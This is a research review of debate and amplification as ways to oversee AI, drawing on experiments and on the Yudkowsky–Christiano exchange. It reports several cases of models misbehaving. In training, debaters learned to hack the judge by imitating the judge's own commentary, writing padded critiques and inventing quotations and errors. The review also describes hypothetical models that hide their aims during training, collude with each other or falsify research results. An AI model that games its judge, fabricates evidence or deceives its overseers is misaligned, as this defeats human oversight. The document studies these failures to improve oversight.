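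In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, such as that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or that it supported exploratory research. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

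Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate about the question they had to answer. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate result is based on only about 90 of the study's 507 human judgements, which were spread over five conditions. The debate group also happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return towards chance. Even 57.6% accuracy on two-option questions is a weak basis for supervising anything important.

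Pooling such judges' verdicts, or keeping only the confident ones, can improve accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a larger sample of people who had read debates, those who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone. A training process could use only the confident verdicts, but it would have to discard many debates.

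Model judges did not benefit in the same way. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so a debate could add little. That explains a small gain better than a loss. The smallest models may have been unable to evaluate the arguments.

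In another test, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to judge debates starting from a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started with a true belief, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with a false one. Some other models did correct their false beliefs. Adding judges didn't reliably help, since panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three. These results are a problem for the original plan to have models judge most debates.

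### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, investigates why model judges benefit from debate in some cases and not others. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because the proposer doesn't have to defend an answer assigned at random.

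The researchers tried five pairs of models and scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic helped three pairs:

- **Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5:** a gain of 15.7 points on logic puzzles.
- **Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash:** a gain of 14 points on logic puzzles.
- **Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B:** a gain of 14 points on programming, which shrank to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge.

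Two pairs of less capable models showed no significant change. The critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge then checked what the critic said. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage can't explain why the results differed.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gives an example of each outcome. In the first, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number. The program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three points with a total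 of three, saw that the total had to be at least five, and rejected the program.

In the second example, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included zero, but it described a special case that did not exist in the code and dismissed the objection with high confidence. With that pair of models, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 31% when there was one.

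The critic's first message accounted for nearly all the benefit. Further rebuttals left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases, which fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that extra rounds made no difference. Rebuttals may matter more once debaters train against a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that extra turns helped in training when the judge was weak.

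Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the same group's earlier results were mostly negative. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions with smaller models. The format is also much less competitive than a standard debate, since the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. One reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* commented that this was closer to a grader with extra help than to adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The gains are good evidence that independent criticism helps, but weaker evidence on whether an honest debater can beat a determined liar.

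### As the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the model. They used Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between the players' ratings. A player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. In their debates, two equally capable models argued about questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' success stayed about the same as their capability changed.

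From results like these, the researchers estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, with each model supervising a somewhat stronger one. When the final model was 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate. The estimates were between 9% and 14% for their three other tests, which were a social deduction game, a search for deliberately hidden flaws in code, and a simulated war game. All of these estimates fell further as the gap grew.

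Those estimates assume that the two debaters argue against each other, and that the trends continue for models more capable than those tested. Either assumption could fail with superhuman debaters. Today's models are also poor stand-ins for a skilled liar, since their developers train them to be honest. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a test in which people who could not program were to judge debates about code. The researchers abandoned it, mainly because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions and made too many mistakes on hard ones.

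Using skilled human debaters doesn't fully solve this problem either. Michael and colleagues warned that their debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would have fooled the judge. If so, the 84% accuracy reflects the liars' limitations as well as the strength of debate. Researchers can't settle this by reading the transcripts, because they would have to think of a better lie themselves and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

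In most of these experiments, the researchers picked the false answer and told a debater to defend it, so judges faced an ordinary sample of false claims. A model trained against a judge could look for the claims that judge is most likely to get wrong. A judge who is right 88% of the time on the researchers' questions might do far worse on questions the debater chose.

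## Could a superhuman AI mislead the judge or pass the training with the wrong aims?

In amplification, the model learns to copy a team's answers instead of trying to win a judge's approval, so it might avoid this problem. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that copying would not make the method safe. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) includes replies by Christiano, who agreed that the difficulties were real but thought researchers could overcome them.

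### Does a team of aligned assistants stay aligned?

Yudkowsky's first objection is that a system built from aligned parts may not be aligned. He uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. A well-meaning person in the room can't use their good intentions to shape a conversation they don't understand. Similarly, thousands of assistants who each see one small question might carry out a harmful plan that none of them could recognise.

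Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong result. He wanted to keep such optimisation out of the first agents and every later round, rather than rely on good parts to make a good whole. He conceded that well-meaning agents can run a harmful search without knowing it, so amplification works only if a team can become more capable without such searches.

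Yudkowsky doubted that a team of limited assistants could solve problems far beyond its members' abilities. He imagined assistants who work for one day each, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. If they did it by blindly operating a program smarter than themselves, the first objection would apply again. He also thought the comparison with AlphaGo was misleading, because an amplified team has no equivalent of Go's score to correct its mistakes.

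Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each worked for only a short time, and he suggested testing this on simple tasks. Experiments like Ought's have since tested it but haven't settled the question.

The third objection concerns imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, which Yudkowsky found the most interesting idea in the proposal. The copy would have no hidden extra behavior, whereas ordinary training can check that a program does what people asked but not that it does nothing else. For example, a tester could confirm that a program solves Rubik's cubes without noticing that it also sends out phone signals.

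However, copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy people exactly would therefore already be dangerously capable, and developers would need some other way to trust it. A rougher copy might differ from the person in ways that no human checker could detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said that his approach didn't depend on it. He relied on a smarter overseer that could inspect the workings of the model it was training, and on techniques that keep a model from behaving terribly even in the worst case. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". His reply answers the objection but makes amplification depend on two other unsolved problems.

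### Could the debaters manipulate the judge?

Yudkowsky also argued in 2018 that a system much smarter than its overseers would by default learn to hack them if it were trained to win their approval, because people "are not secure systems". He and others at MIRI expect superhuman debaters to do the same to a human judge. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, he added that human raters make predictable errors, and that sufficiently intelligent AIs could probably act as a single agent even when set against each other.

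Debate's supporters reply that if one debater tries to manipulate the judge, the other is equally capable and earns a reward for exposing it. But this works only if manipulating the judge is harder than explaining the manipulation to them. Some software bugs let an attacker take over a computer as soon as it reads a message, so a warning that arrives afterwards is useless. If people have a comparable weakness, the first debater to exploit it wins. Even without such a weakness, the judge might hear both debaters accuse each other of manipulation and believe the wrong one.

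In Khan and colleagues' tournament, more persuasive debaters gained more from arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, which supports the reply. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. It notes that even trained judges make errors in statistical reasoning and tend to give too much weight to the first figure they hear (anchoring). The study examined whether rhetorical strategies can give one side an advantage even in debates with a known correct answer.

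None of these debaters was superhuman. Experiments with today's models can reveal weaknesses in the reply, but they can't show that it would hold against a debater who understands the judge far better than the experimenters do.

### Systematic errors

A debater can win unfairly by steering the argument towards questions that the judge gets wrong. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows that systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win.

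Suppose again that an argument has 1,000 bottom questions, and that the judge always gets ten of them wrong. If the debate ended at a random question, it would end at one of these ten 1% of the time. But Bob chooses the path, and if he knows which ones the judge gets wrong, he can lead an honest Alice to one of them every time. A dishonest Alice can also base her argument on a false claim that she knows the judge will accept.

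Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries with diverse members might help. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of AI judges that discussed a debate before answering. In panels of seven similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but didn't improve the accuracy of the similar panels. However, the debaters argued for assigned statements and weren't searching for errors that the whole panel shared.

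### Training debaters to win

Testing for judge hacking requires training debaters against a judge, which most experiments so far have not done. An early attempt in 2023 produced no significant gain in judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a model to debate against itself about stories hidden from the judge, with half the debaters arguing for a wrong answer. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy in this way.

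Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test in 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a single Gemini model learned to play both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

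When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to use an authoritative tone and to add commentary that imitated the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her answers included this imitation. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob in the game, the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

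| How Alice trained | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Lasting accuracy matters more here than the extra two points. On tasks with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

Debate achieved this without making Bob honest. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

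Some versions of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so at first but rarely by the end, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable, although she too resorted to emphatic language and accusations.

In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to tell which solutions were right, but made only slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge. This counts against the hope that an honest expert can simply explain what is wrong. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for Bob to learn from.

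The researchers also found that hacking carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A judge may make the same mistake on every topic, while each mathematics problem needs its own solution. A few exploitable tasks could therefore teach a model habits that it uses everywhere.

The same paper discusses an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) with a similar design but a worse result. Solvers became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Solvers can improve even as the judge gets worse, provided the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose the attacks cut a correct solution's chance of acceptance from 90% to 30%, and an incorrect one's from 40% to 10%. The judge is now much worse, but the solver still does better by being right. The critic had the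 last word and gained nothing from honesty, so different rules might help. The DeepMind researchers note that Wells and colleagues used an easier set of problems, most of which the solver could already do.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Gould and colleagues (2026) found that optimising the critic added little, but they chose the best of several outputs instead of training the models, so they could only find strategies the models already sometimes used. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

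All of these tasks had answers that researchers could check. Kenton, Janzer and their co-authors warn that a persuasive but wrong argument may be much harder to spot on tasks where correctness is ambiguous or depends on values, and those tasks need debate most. Their judge and debaters were also similar models, while a superhuman AI would differ from people in many more ways.

### Could a model pass the training with the wrong aims?

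The discussion so far has been about outer alignment, or whether the training signal rewards the behaviour people want. Even a perfect judge would not guarantee inner alignment, which is whether the trained model adopts the aim that the signal rewards. A model with other aims might debate honestly during training because it expects that it would otherwise lose the chance to pursue them.

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, including several versions of amplification and one of debate. He asked whether each would achieve outer and inner alignment, and whether it would be competitive in training cost and performance. For amplification by imitation, outer alignment depends on whether an ideal version of the team would give trustworthy answers. In that ideal version, a person can consult endless copies of themselves, and each copy can do the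 same. For debate, outer alignment depends on whether honesty is the best way to win.

For inner alignment, Hubinger supplemented the training signal in both debate and amplification. He paired debate with transparency tools, which let people examine what a model is computing. He paired amplification either with an overseer that uses such tools during training or with relaxed adversarial training, in which the overseer looks for descriptions of situations where the model would behave unacceptably, without having to construct the exact input. Relaxed adversarial training could catch a model that behaves acceptably until it recognises an event its trainers can't fake. It works only if the overseer understands the model well enough to predict what it would do.

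Yudkowsky compares the problem to evolution, where natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up with hundreds of other goals. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano replied that nobody was trying to prevent this during evolution, whereas AI trainers can create situations where the intended aim conflicts with likely substitutes, and can use an overseer almost as smart as the model. He thought training an AI to accept correction would be more like breeding animals for docility than like breeding them to care about one precise goal.

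Training has corrected bad behaviour in one simple case. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but she soon learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. However, she sometimes revealed her instructions in her answers, and nothing in the set-up gave her a reason to save her wrong answers until training was over. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and leave tests of models with learned, hidden aims for later work.

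### The UK safety case sketch

In 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They wrote a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, perhaps by reporting false results. The argument has four steps:

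1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays about as honest after deployment.
4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

The first step needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that training has tried enough alternative strategies. A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them. Two debaters could also settle into ignoring flaws in each other's arguments. Either would gain by pointing out a flaw, but training can reinforce this only if a debater tries it. The sketch suggests some ways to obtain such guarantees but doesn't establish that any would work. It also barely addresses collusion between the debaters and an AI judge.

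The second step needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, and it needs human input good enough to settle the final questions in a debate. We can't take this for granted, because in the training experiments Bob became good at his game by exaggerating and nitpicking.

For the third step, the company keeps using debate to train the agent on the work it does after deployment. Otherwise, new kinds of task could make the agent less honest without anyone noticing. The sketch depends only on this training keeping lies infrequent, not on it preventing every lie.

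This is why the argument applies only in low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't cause a catastrophe. If an agent falsifies one experiment in a hundred, colleagues can repeat important experiments and continued training can lower the rate. But if a single action by the agent could cause irreversible harm, correcting the agent afterwards is too late. Research inside an AI company is low-stakes only if the company doesn't let a single result decide whether to release a dangerous system.

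### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Irving still works on scalable oversight, at Resolution. He and Yudkowsky debated it for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky says that aligning superintelligent AI is roughly "beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signals strong disagreement.

Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an interview in a personal capacity in November 2026. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they speed up research.

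In January 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers listed scalable oversight among their recommended research directions, including ways to train models well despite systematic errors in the feedback. In March 2025, OpenAI said it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AGI safety, "amplified oversight" means using AI to help people supervise a model as if they understood all the reasons for its output, or as close to that as possible. Debate is one of the main approaches to amplified oversight. The plan adds monitoring and access controls as a second line of defence in case a model is misaligned anyway.
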